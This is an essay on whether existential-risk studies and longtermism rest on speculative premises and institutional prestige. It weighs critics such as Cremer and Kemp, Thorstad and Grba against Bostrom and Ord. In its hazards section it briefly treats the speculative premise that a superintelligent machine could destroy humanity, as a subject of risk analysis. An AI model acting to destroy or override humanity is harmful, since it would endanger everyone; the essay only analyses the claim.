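# The charge that existential-risk philosophy rests on speculation and institutional prestige

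## The charge, the field and its institutions

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field concerned with how humanity could die out or lose its future for good, and what people might do about it. It took shape in the early 2000s, largely through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It overlaps with longtermism, an ethical position about how much the distant future should weigh in present decisions. Writers in both areas have published popular books, advised governments and drawn large donations from technology entrepreneurs. Critics say that these writers' conclusions depend on speculation, and that the public takes the conclusions seriously because the writers work at places like Oxford and Cambridge.

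### The basic terms

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the field its first standard definition. A risk is existential if a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as such a risk, but not a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from it, however many people it killed. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that this definition is needlessly strict and treats planetary-scale violence as a lesser category. Bostrom had already partly answered this objection by writing that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable or minor.

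Bostrom's treatment of probability matters more for the charge. He defines the probability of a risk as "the best current subjective estimate", so something can count as an existential risk even when no real danger exists. His example is the first atomic bomb detonation, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still lists it as the first human-made existential risk because the people involved had some reason to worry. This convention is sensible for anyone who has to decide before the facts are known, but it means that we cannot tell from the label "existential risk" whether the feared event can happen.

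Bostrom revised the definition in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Cremer and Kemp (2021) quote the new wording in *Democratising Risk*. It covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of life's potential "for desirable future development". Under the typology in Bostrom's article, humanity can also fail by never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Even a comfortable technological plateau would therefore count as a failure if it were permanent.

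*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), one of the field's best-known popular books, defines existential risks more briefly, as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord, a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote it, gives three ways this could happen: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. He distinguishes the risk from an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction itself (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). By "humanity" he does not mean to exclude animals or whatever beings might succeed us.

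Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time" (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, in *Essays on Longtermism*). The long run here means thousands or even millions of years, well beyond the decades that politicians mean by the long term. When a government pays extra to bury nuclear waste so that it harms nobody ten thousand years from now, it does in one small area what longtermists want done generally.

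Strong longtermism goes further. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it as the view that what matters most about our present actions is their effect on the far future, meaning from about a hundred years on. More precisely, they claim that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends unrestricted money or which career a person chooses, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. They compare this to a teenager choosing what to study, for whom the fun of the next few years matters much less than the decades after.

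The calculations behind this usually run on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is distributing antimalarial bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The smallest future population in their table of scenarios is 100 trillion people. If that many people will live provided humanity survives, a $100 donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion saves an expected 0.1 lives, four times what the bednets achieve. Nobody could measure a change in probability that small, and much of the dispute over evidence is about what could justify using such a number in the calculation.

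The effective altruism movement connects these ideas to money and careers. Ord helped start it, and describes its members as people who use evidence and reason to try to do "as much good as possible". A typical effective altruist compares charities by lives saved per dollar and gives to bednets instead of a local museum. Ord first focused on poverty, pledging at least a tenth of his income to fight it. He turned to existential risk later and, he writes, reluctantly.

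### The institutions

Two of the main centres were at Oxford. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. From 2018 to July 2025, philosophers, economists and psychologists at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how to do the most good. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside the universities, began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, according to Cremer and Kemp.

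A later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) places most of the field in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics are therefore broadly right about the geography, though the field's presence in the Bay Area is due more to the technology industry than to any university's reputation.

### Two accusations in one

The evidential part of the charge is that the premises have weak support, including claims about how many people the future could hold, whether anyone can change its course, how likely catastrophe is, and what advanced AI would do. Critics can find much to support this charge in the field's founding paper. Bostrom listed "the unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature of the subject" among the reasons why so few people had studied it. He then ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how probable he thought they were. He put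 the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live third, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm assertion.

The institutional part is about readers. It says that they trust the conclusions because of where the authors work. Put together, the two yield an argument that critics seldom write out in full:

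1. Readers' confidence in conclusions about existential risk rests partly on the authors' affiliation with prestigious universities.
2. Such an affiliation does not certify the premises behind those conclusions.
3. So readers' confidence exceeds the support that the premises have.

The argument has a gap, because people can believe something for a poor reason and still believe it no more strongly than the evidence warrants. Someone might trust a bridge because they like the engineer's letterhead, but if the engineer's calculations are sound, their level of confidence is still right. The institutional part of the charge, taken alone, establishes only that readers have been careless. To get from the first two steps to the third, a critic has to add the evidential part, which is that the premises are weak when judged on their own.

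Step 1 is also harder to show than it looks. Cremer and Kemp point out that Boris Johnson referred to Ord when he was British prime minister, and that a vision-setting report from the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk. This shows influence, but it leaves open whether Johnson or the UN's drafters would have paid less attention to the same ideas from an unknown college. Ord introduces himself as an Oxford philosopher and lists the World Health Organization and the World Bank among the bodies he has advised, but in the same introduction he directs readers who want the technical detail to his endnotes and appendices. Since readers get both his credentials and the means to check his claims, we cannot tell from the book's success which of the two persuaded them.

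Existential-risk philosophy could rest on speculative premises without relying on institutional prestige, or the reverse. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his 2002 article came out, three years before FHI existed, and the copy on his website now has "Oxford University" under his name. The article's nanotechnology scenario is equally plausible with either affiliation. If the scenario is weak, it is weak even for readers who never looked at the byline and were convinced by the argument alone.

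Conversely, readers can accept a well-supported premise because of the standing of its source. In discussing asteroids, Bostrom gives an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. Geological and astronomical evidence supports this figure, but hardly any readers will check it, and most will accept it because scientists at respectable institutions endorse it.

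### Who makes the charge

Critics differ in which accusation they press. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote as insiders at FHI and CSER respectively, say that the field's dominant school builds contested moral views into its account of risk. They call this school the "techno-utopian approach", a label its targets dispute. They also call the field elitist, but write that showing a view is unrepresentative does not settle whether it is right. This distinction is close to the one between the charge's two parts, institutional prestige and speculation.

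David Thorstad, whom the Global Priorities Institute's publication list marks as staff, asserts that standard calculations of the value of reducing existential risk rely on mistaken assumptions and are far too high. His criticism concerns only the evidence. Greaves, MacAskill and Thorstad all worked at the same Oxford institute, so a reader who trusts Oxford cannot tell from that alone which of them to believe, which illustrates step 2 fairly directly.

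Three other critics write more about ideology, money and political effect. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote from within the field, calls longtermism a dangerous secular creed. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru says that effective altruists are pushing a harmful brand of AI safety. The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) that longtermists neglect present problems and don't question the political system behind those problems.

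### A recent statement of the whole charge

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025) combines nearly all of this. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, published the paper in the proceedings of xCoAx, a conference on computation, communication and aesthetics. He traces speculation about AI from science fiction, through quasi-religious hopes for a technological singularity (a point at which machine progress becomes explosive and irreversible), to existential-risk studies and effective altruism.

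Grba's evidential case is mainly that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence against which to measure a machine's level, and that the arrival of human-level or superhuman AI would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate predictions of it against past cases. On prestige, he claims that a "veneer of scientific rigor" in existential-risk work on AI serves "sly business agendas" and gives the technology industry often unearned respectability. In his account researchers lend authority to companies, rather than universities lending it to researchers as in the usual version of the charge. He attributes the field's own rise to its appeal to Silicon Valley and the money that came with it. He presents no evidence about why readers believe what they read, so he offers little support for step 1.

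Much of Grba's evidence against the field is second-hand. His list of its faults (ambiguous definitions, arbitrary categories of risk, an unrepresentative ethics, dangerous remedies) closely follows the abstract of Cremer and Kemp's paper, which he cites throughout. Treating him as an independent critic therefore partly counts their criticisms twice.

Grba also asserts a good deal more than he argues. He writes that Bostrom never explains in the book *Superintelligence* how a superintelligence would emerge, though a few sentences earlier he describes the book as speculation about superintelligence's "pathways", and its subtitle begins with "Paths". He reports that the 2002 essay defines existential risk as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. This paraphrase omits extinction, which is the first half of the actual definition, and technological maturity comes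 from the 2013 typology. Cremer and Kemp make a similar mistake. The underlying complaint has some basis, since in 2002 Bostrom did count a permanent failure to develop into "posthumanity" as an existential disaster, but a reader who relied only on Grba would get the definition wrong. In his note on funders, Grba writes that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but the Cremer and Kemp footnote he cites lists Buterin as a donor.

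Grba's largest leap is to conclude, from the lack of a definition and of precedents, that most speculation about AI, and the study of existential risk from it, has no legitimacy as a basis for policy. That reasoning would also rule out legitimate concerns. The people who built the first atomic bomb had no precedent either, but they still had good reason to ask whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The lack of precedents does undermine confident numerical estimates of such risks, and on that point Grba's objection holds despite the other mistakes in the argument.

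## What makes a premise speculative

"Speculative" can refer to at least three faults, each with a different remedy, but critics of existential-risk research often treat them as one.

A premise may be speculative because nobody has tested it yet, although somebody could. The claim that an existing vaccine would work against a new strain of influenza is speculative in this way until someone runs a trial.

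Some premises can't be tested in advance, because the only conclusive test is the event itself. For example, researchers can't conclusively test whether anyone would survive an all-out nuclear war, though they can study the blast, the smoke and the effects on crops separately.

A premise can also be undefended, meaning that it depends on a model of how the world works that nobody has set out in enough detail to check. Thorstad gave an example in *David Thorstad*, a podcast episode hosted by Pierson and Gibert. Many longtermists think that if humanity survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can), it will use the technology to prevent later catastrophes. Thorstad said that he knew of no paper arguing for this at length, and that the longest argument he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He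 declines to write a rebuttal because he would only be "fighting speculation with speculation".

An undefended premise may also be untested or untestable in advance, so critics should say which fault they mean. They can fairly criticize a researcher for leaving a premise undefended, since defending it only requires writing the argument down, but not for failing to test something untestable.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

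A motor insurer deals with ordinary risk. It doesn't know which drivers will crash next year, but it can tell from millions of past policies roughly how many will. Under deep uncertainty, there is neither enough data nor an agreed model to determine the probabilities, so two competent analysts can study the same evidence, make no mistakes, and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

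This makes expected value hard to use. If the defensible probabilities of some catastrophe run from one in a million to one in a hundred, the expected value of preventing it varies by a factor of 10,000, and the formula doesn't determine which probability to use. Bostrom's advice to use the best current subjective estimate produces a number, but another careful person may arrive at a very different one. Grba, following Cremer and Kemp, similarly writes that expected value is hard to apply rigorously to existential risks.

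*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, argues that analysts cannot even list the events to which they would attach probabilities, because many of the risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated". It uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, as when a town builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood on record. The paper proposes that analysts generate catastrophic scenarios systematically and then estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as underwriters do when they price insurance. This would make the guesses more orderly and easier to criticise, but the probabilities would still depend on which scenarios the analysts had thought of.

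Defenders of the field reply that everyone who manages risk works with imperfect evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that Roger Boisjoly and other engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the paper treats the difference between evidence and judgement as one of degree. It adds that when doing nothing is one of the options, nobody can avoid relying on imprecise and contested probabilities. I think the paper is right about the need to decide, but the difference in degree is large, because Boisjoly had seen damaged seals from earlier shuttle flights and human extinction has no precedent.

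### Four hazards compared

Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers should compare risks that have "different quantities of evidence and degrees of plausibility", and say the field has not settled on an answer. This section considers some hazards one at a time, starting with the one that has the most evidence.

Asteroid impact is barely speculative. Craters record past impacts, and telescope surveys have found most of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across. Astronomers predict whether a particular asteroid will hit by using a well-tested theory of gravity to calculate its path from its position, speed and mass. Smaller impacts happen often enough to check estimates of their frequency. The only part that can't be tested in advance is whether a given impact would kill everyone, since the last impact known to have caused a mass extinction happened long before humans existed.

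The evidence for nuclear winter comes mainly from climate models. In the standard account, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and the soot blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Climate scientists have published these models and debated them in detail, so the premise has been defended. It cannot be tested as a whole in advance, but parts of it have been tested. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 showed that particles high in the atmosphere can ruin summers on other continents. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991, however, did not cause the widespread cooling that some scientists had predicted, because most of the smoke stayed too low. The claim that nuclear winter would cause extinction depends on the further premise that no group anywhere would manage to feed itself, which a climate model cannot establish.

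An engineered pandemic has partial precedents. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, states have run biological weapons programmes, and in 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. No one has confirmed a pandemic that began with a deliberately designed pathogen. Much of this premise is untested, and a laboratory could find out how lethal and contagious a virus can become only by making it. Grba lists the danger of causing a calamity by researching it among the field's faults, and here the worry is serious. As with nuclear winter, the claim that such a disease would kill everyone cannot be tested in advance.

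There has never been a superintelligent machine, so the claim that one would destroy humanity can't be tested in advance. Some of the premises behind it are untested but could be tested. For example, researchers can study how existing AI systems behave when their goals conflict with their instructions. Other premises have been defended in academic work. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he wrote a paper against the singularity hypothesis because Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had defended it this way, which gave him arguments to answer. The claim that a friendly superintelligence would keep us safe permanently had no such defence when he spoke. Calling the whole subject speculative is therefore accurate but not very useful, because it doesn't show which premises can be tested or which have been defended.

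### A mismatch between method and object

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods object more generally that existential-risk writers apply probabilistic reasoning, a method made for measurable things, to speculative metaphysics. Bostrom's ranked list of "bangs" (his word for sudden extinctions) puts asteroids and pandemics on the same scale as the shutdown of a simulated universe. Bostrom gives no calculations for the ranking, though it looks like the result of one. Schuster and Woods call this a "rhetoric of probability", in which talk of likelihood prompts further speculation and takes the place of working anything out.

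Schuster and Woods also object to the list as a form of argument. They compare it to a government briefing, where someone has already distilled the issues and the reader only has to absorb them. That is a fair description of how a reader can miss an undefended premise. They accept the use of imagination, and they credit Bostrom with being open-minded enough to consider any conceivable end of the world. But they complain that he wants both the freedom of science fiction and the authority of risk analysis.

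The objection is strongest against the simulation scenario. Schuster and Woods point out that if we live in a simulation, extinction no longer means what biologists mean by it, and it is unclear what evidence could bear on the probability of a shutdown. The objection is much weaker against asteroid risk, where the method suits the subject well.

Another of their arguments is too broad. They note that people could verify an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, only after everyone was gone. This is also true of a fatal asteroid, yet astronomers estimate that risk by counting smaller impacts. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends the same check more generally. If a theory of some disaster also predicts smaller and more common ones, researchers can compare those predictions with what has happened. The argument from verification therefore works only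 where a catastrophe has no smaller versions, or where experts dispute which smaller events count as versions of it.

Grba reports a related criticism from the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2021), who accuses Bostrom of using hypothetical technologies as a pretext for reviving "first philosophy", the attempt to establish what the world is like by reasoning alone. Pigliucci thinks science took over that job centuries ago. The criticism also fits the simulation scenario, since Bostrom reaches it almost entirely by reasoning about what advanced civilisations might do with their computers.

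But armchair reasoning sometimes catches mistakes that scientists have missed, and one of the better examples involves Bostrom. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Earth, the Moon and the visible stars are still here. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so our survival is poor evidence that the collisions are safe.

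According to Ord and colleagues, the collider had by then been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the correction revealed no new danger. They also needed a scientific model of how fast planets form, so philosophical reasoning alone was not enough. Still, the case shows that philosophers can contribute to physics. Pigliucci's complaint therefore has to be that some of Bostrom's premises are not tested against any evidence, and this has to be shown for each premise separately.

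### Speculation as a tool of science

Scientists speculate too, and the philosopher Adrian Currie has defended the practice in historical sciences such as geology and palaeontology, where researchers cannot rerun the past and much of the evidence has disappeared. Dresow explains in *wild thing*, an essay on speculation about the Earth's history, that Currie (2018) considers "empirically-grounded speculation" legitimate in these fields. On Currie's account, a speculative idea is justified by opening up lines of inquiry, and we should judge it by what it produces as well as by whether it is true.

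One of Dresow's examples of outrageous speculation is the Nemesis hypothesis. In 1984 astronomers suggested that the Sun has a dim companion star, which sends comets towards the Earth every 26 million years or so and causes mass extinctions. They had not seen the star, but they had an apparent pattern in the fossil record and an idea that other people could test by looking for the star. Later infrared surveys found no such star. The hypothesis was probably wrong, but it was still reasonable science. Dresow doesn't consider all wild ideas equally acceptable, since he contrasts "well-controlled" speculation with "dangerous" speculation.

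Some existential-risk speculation does well by Currie's standard. Worries about colliders led physicists to write better safety arguments, and worries about nuclear winter led to decades of climate modelling. The simulation scenario has led to much philosophy but few, if any, measurements.

Currie's defence only justifies investigating an idea, which takes much less evidence than believing it or redirecting large sums of money because of it. An astronomer who spent a year looking for Nemesis lost only that time, but people may die if a donor moves money from malaria to a catastrophe that was never going to happen, and a productive research programme doesn't make up for those deaths. Existential-risk writers who want to influence policy need a stronger justification than Currie's.

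Thorstad worries about turning speculation into forecasts. He told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast combines some tracking of the truth with random noise and the systematic bias of the forecaster or their community. When events are very hard to predict, he thinks noise and bias dominate. Averaging many forecasts reduces the noise, because random errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the forecasters share. Thorstad sees signs of such a bias when effective altruists all shift their estimates of what will kill us together, by orders of magnitude.

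Thorstad thinks a rational listener would almost completely ignore such a forecast. But he expects that people would treat one from him as an expert's considered judgement, so he prefers not to make any. This is the nearest thing to a direct link between the two halves of the charge, speculation and prestige, because the weaker the evidence behind a forecast, the more of its influence must come from the person who makes it. But someone who has to set a budget will act on some estimate of the risk, even an unstated one, and if careful people like Thorstad refuse to supply it, she may take it from someone less careful.

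### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a way to reason about estimates that rest on uncertain arguments. All three were at the Future of Humanity Institute when they wrote the paper. They start from a report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. What the report has really given, they say, is the probability of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

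P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the report is right and the catastrophe happens anyway. The second covers the case where the report is wrong because of a false theory, a poor model or an arithmetic error.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first product is about one in a billion (0.000000001 × 0.999), and the second is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

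A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The American weapons designers were excellent physicists who knew the work was dangerous, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

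The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate, and they assume a value for it in their example. If that value were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, close to the report's original estimate. We therefore can't use the formula to determine how dangerous something is, though it does show that a tiny estimate can depend heavily on a number the report left out.

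The possibility of error in the underlying science weakens very confident reassurances about risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody could show that the chance of an error in the physics is anywhere near that small. The collider has since run for years without such a disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

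The same reasoning applies to confident predictions of doom. Ord and colleagues briefly note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one. They add that moderate estimates hardly change, but this is true only if the argument is fairly reliable. The first row of the table below is their example, and the other rows use invented numbers to show the effect.

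| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 99.9% | 10% | 5% | about 90% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | about 5% |

In the second row, the chance of escaping the catastrophe rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in ten. The last row is probably closer to many arguments about unprecedented technologies, for which a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would be far too low. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were 30% instead, the overall figure would rise to 20%. A critic therefore can't assume that a weak argument for danger means less danger, because the risk may be real for reasons the argument missed.

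Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that we should take the safety report at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The practical remedy is to find more arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. In it, Mangano and Steven Giddings first argue that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. They then argue that any that didn't decay would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Finally, they argue that if such black holes could shed their charge and consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still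 see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues still wanted more work on the chance of error before the collider ran.

Nobody can begin this process with an undefended premise. Using the formula requires estimating how likely the argument is to be sound, and a paragraph in a forum comment has too few steps to check.

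## The moral premises built into existential risk

Some of this field's premises are about what is worth protecting, so evidence about volcanoes or viruses can't settle them. Judging whether humanity has lost its potential for a good future requires some idea of what a good future is. Cremer and Kemp think the field's founders chose an idea that few people would accept and built it into the definition of existential risk. The 2021 paper and the 2024 book chapter make nearly the same case.

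### Three pillars

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value exploring ways of living beyond the present human ones, perhaps as modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds with much longer and happier lives. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, so they count adding a happy person to the world as a gain, just like making an existing person happier. Someone who accepts all three views will conclude that a technologically advanced future could contain far more value than the present, that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

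Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that real examples fit to different degrees, as real economies fit the model of capitalism. They accept that many authors hold only some of the three beliefs. This makes the criticism hard to apply to particular authors, since an objection to transhumanism is irrelevant to one who never relies on it. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest figure for the future population, 100 trillion people, doesn't depend on cyborgs or digital minds, because ten billion ordinary humans per century would reach it in a million years.

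In the forum post that announced the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they agree with parts of all three pillars. They object, however, to a whole field depending on the pillars.

### A comfortable world as a catastrophe

One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 typology classes this as an existential catastrophe, along with the extinction of humanity in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject the idea that the two are morally equivalent.

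Bostrom's typology counts both outcomes as catastrophes, but that doesn't quite commit him to the idea that they are equally bad. A total utilitarian would much prefer the billion-year society to extinction. If it had ten billion members at any time and they lived for 80 years each, it would contain about 125 quadrillion lives. But this number is tiny next to the populations that Bostrom imagines for a spacefaring civilisation, so on his view both outcomes lose almost everything that was at stake. Most people who aren't transhumanists would find that odd, since the members of the billion-year society might have no complaint about their lives.

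The classification affects what people recommend. Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's 2002 remark that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil", because by his definition failing to develop technological civilisation is itself an existential disaster. Giving up technology therefore can't count as a way to safety. Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what to do if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. One answer it gives is worldwide real-time surveillance, in which everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp think this traps humanity, which must either develop dangerous technologies and accept the surveillance, or stop and suffer the catastrophe of stagnation.

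The trap is easier to escape than they suggest. Bostrom's proposal applies only if there is such an invention, although, as they point out, he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. More importantly, a ban on one weapon or one kind of AI need not permanently stop all other progress, so even a convinced transhumanist could support it. Bostrom's definition rules out only a permanent halt, or one that blocks some technology the good future needs.

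### What "potential" leaves open

Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord relies on his own ideals when he applies his definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition doesn't mention technological maturity, and it looks neutral because people with very different ideals can all want humanity to fulfil its potential. But Ord counts an unrecovered collapse of civilisation, by which he means a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp say he never explains why a future without farming, cities or writing would be less likely to fulfil our potential, and that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might disagree. Ord also warns of "desired dystopias", and one of his examples is a world that completely renounces further technological progress.

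A commenter under the Cremer and Kemp forum post answered the point about civilisation by putting infant and child mortality in such a future at 48.6% and calling it abhorrent. That is also a value judgement, but almost every parent shares it, whatever their views on cyborgs. The value judgement in Ord's definition is therefore a problem only where people disagree about it, as they would about a society that kept its vaccines and chose to invent nothing more.

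Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's definition is in one way better than Ord's. Bostrom states his standard of a desirable future openly, so a reader who dislikes it can reject it or allow for it. When a definition uses an undefined word like "potential", researchers may build their own ideals into an analysis without noticing. They may also disagree about how much potential must be lost, and how permanently, before a risk counts as existential, so they could classify the same risk differently even if they agree on the facts.

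### Safety first, values later

To handle disagreement about the best future, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security. It would then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is, before doing anything irreversible.

Cremer and Kemp object that the plan is circular. To achieve existential security we must know which risks threaten our potential, but we are supposed to find out what our potential is only afterwards, in the Long Reflection.

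They raise the best reply themselves, which is that we can recognise some threats without agreeing on an ideal. An asteroid strike would remove many futures that people might reasonably want, and almost nobody would choose a nuclear winter.

The reply works well for extinction, which leaves no options, but less well when keeping one option open closes another. The family can't put off deciding whether to sell the house, since selling it ruins one person's plans and keeping it ruins another's. Similarly, some people think slowing research on human enhancement threatens our potential, while others think continuing it does. Calling a stable society a dystopia also requires some view of what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp mention COVID-19, a much smaller crisis, in which people's ideas of a good society clashed as soon as governments had to act.

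### Separating the questions

Their remedy is to divide existential-risk research into four inquiries:

- **Extinction ethics** asks how good or bad human extinction would be, and why.
- **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** asks what contributes to global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **The study of extinction risks** asks how likely humanity is to die out, and what makes this more likely.

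Separating the risk of extinction from judgments about which surviving futures are failures would let a volcanologist estimate the chance that an eruption would kill everyone without deciding whether a world of foragers counts as a failure. This separation is needed in practice because journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century as the chance of extinction, though his figure also covers collapse and dystopia.

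The separation can't be complete, and Cremer and Kemp admit that some questions need more than one of the inquiries. Someone still has to decide which risks deserve study. A researcher who looks only at extinction will neglect a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which many people would consider nearly as bad. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and similar bodies to deliberate on such decisions, with a wider public approving the resulting policies. One commenter under their post complained that the paper leaves out the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. The complaint matters because people who don't exist yet can't attend an assembly, and a majority of the living can vote against their interests every time.

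### Whether a field must share the public's values

Cremer and Kemp first cite philosophers' views as evidence that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative. In the PhilPapers survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 23.6% of respondents identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some utilitarians are total utilitarians. In the 2020 survey, about 31% chose consequentialism, but respondents could choose more than one theory, so the rise may not mean much. None of consequentialism's main rivals had a majority in either survey. Philosophers therefore disagree about morality, and a field built on any other single theory would also be unrepresentative.

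Their evidence on transhumanism is weaker. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey shows who joins a transhumanist society but, as they say, nobody knows how many other people would accept some transhumanist ideas if asked.

Ord answers that people can want to protect humanity for reasons unconnected with utilitarianism. In *The Precipice* he appeals to a duty to the past, since thousands of generations have handed down what they built and ours could be the one that lets it end. He also writes about the virtues and vices of a whole civilisation, which might be reckless or impatient just as a person might. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions without counting people not yet born. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because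 of the suffering and trauma it could cause people, and others hold that humanity is valuable in itself and should therefore survive.

Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to prevent extinction but don't support strong longtermism. They are right, because a duty to our ancestors doesn't become a trillion times stronger if a trillion times as many descendants are possible, so it can't justify the sacrifices that strong longtermism would. Such a duty also gives us no obvious reason to regret a billion comfortable years without new inventions.

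Some commenters thought the practical disagreement was much smaller than the philosophical one. Suppose someone wants eight billion unmodified humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives each future person only 1% of the weight of a living one. With 80-year lifetimes, about ten trillion people would live during that time. At 1% each, they would count for as much as 100 billion living people, or about twelve times the present population. She would therefore put a very high priority on preventing extinction, and would agree with Bostrom about most asteroids and pandemics. She would disagree with him about stagnation, because it is roughly what she wants.

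Another reply is that people in a specialised field need not be representative of the public. Most animal charities are run by people who care especially about animals, and few people call this undemocratic. If those who care most about the far future study it while everyone else works on other things, each group gets more of what it values. The comparison holds for research, but worldwide surveillance would affect people who have never heard of longtermism, and they should have a say before any government adopts it. Defenders can answer that people in a democracy would have a say, because such a large policy would have to get past voters, courts and rival interests.

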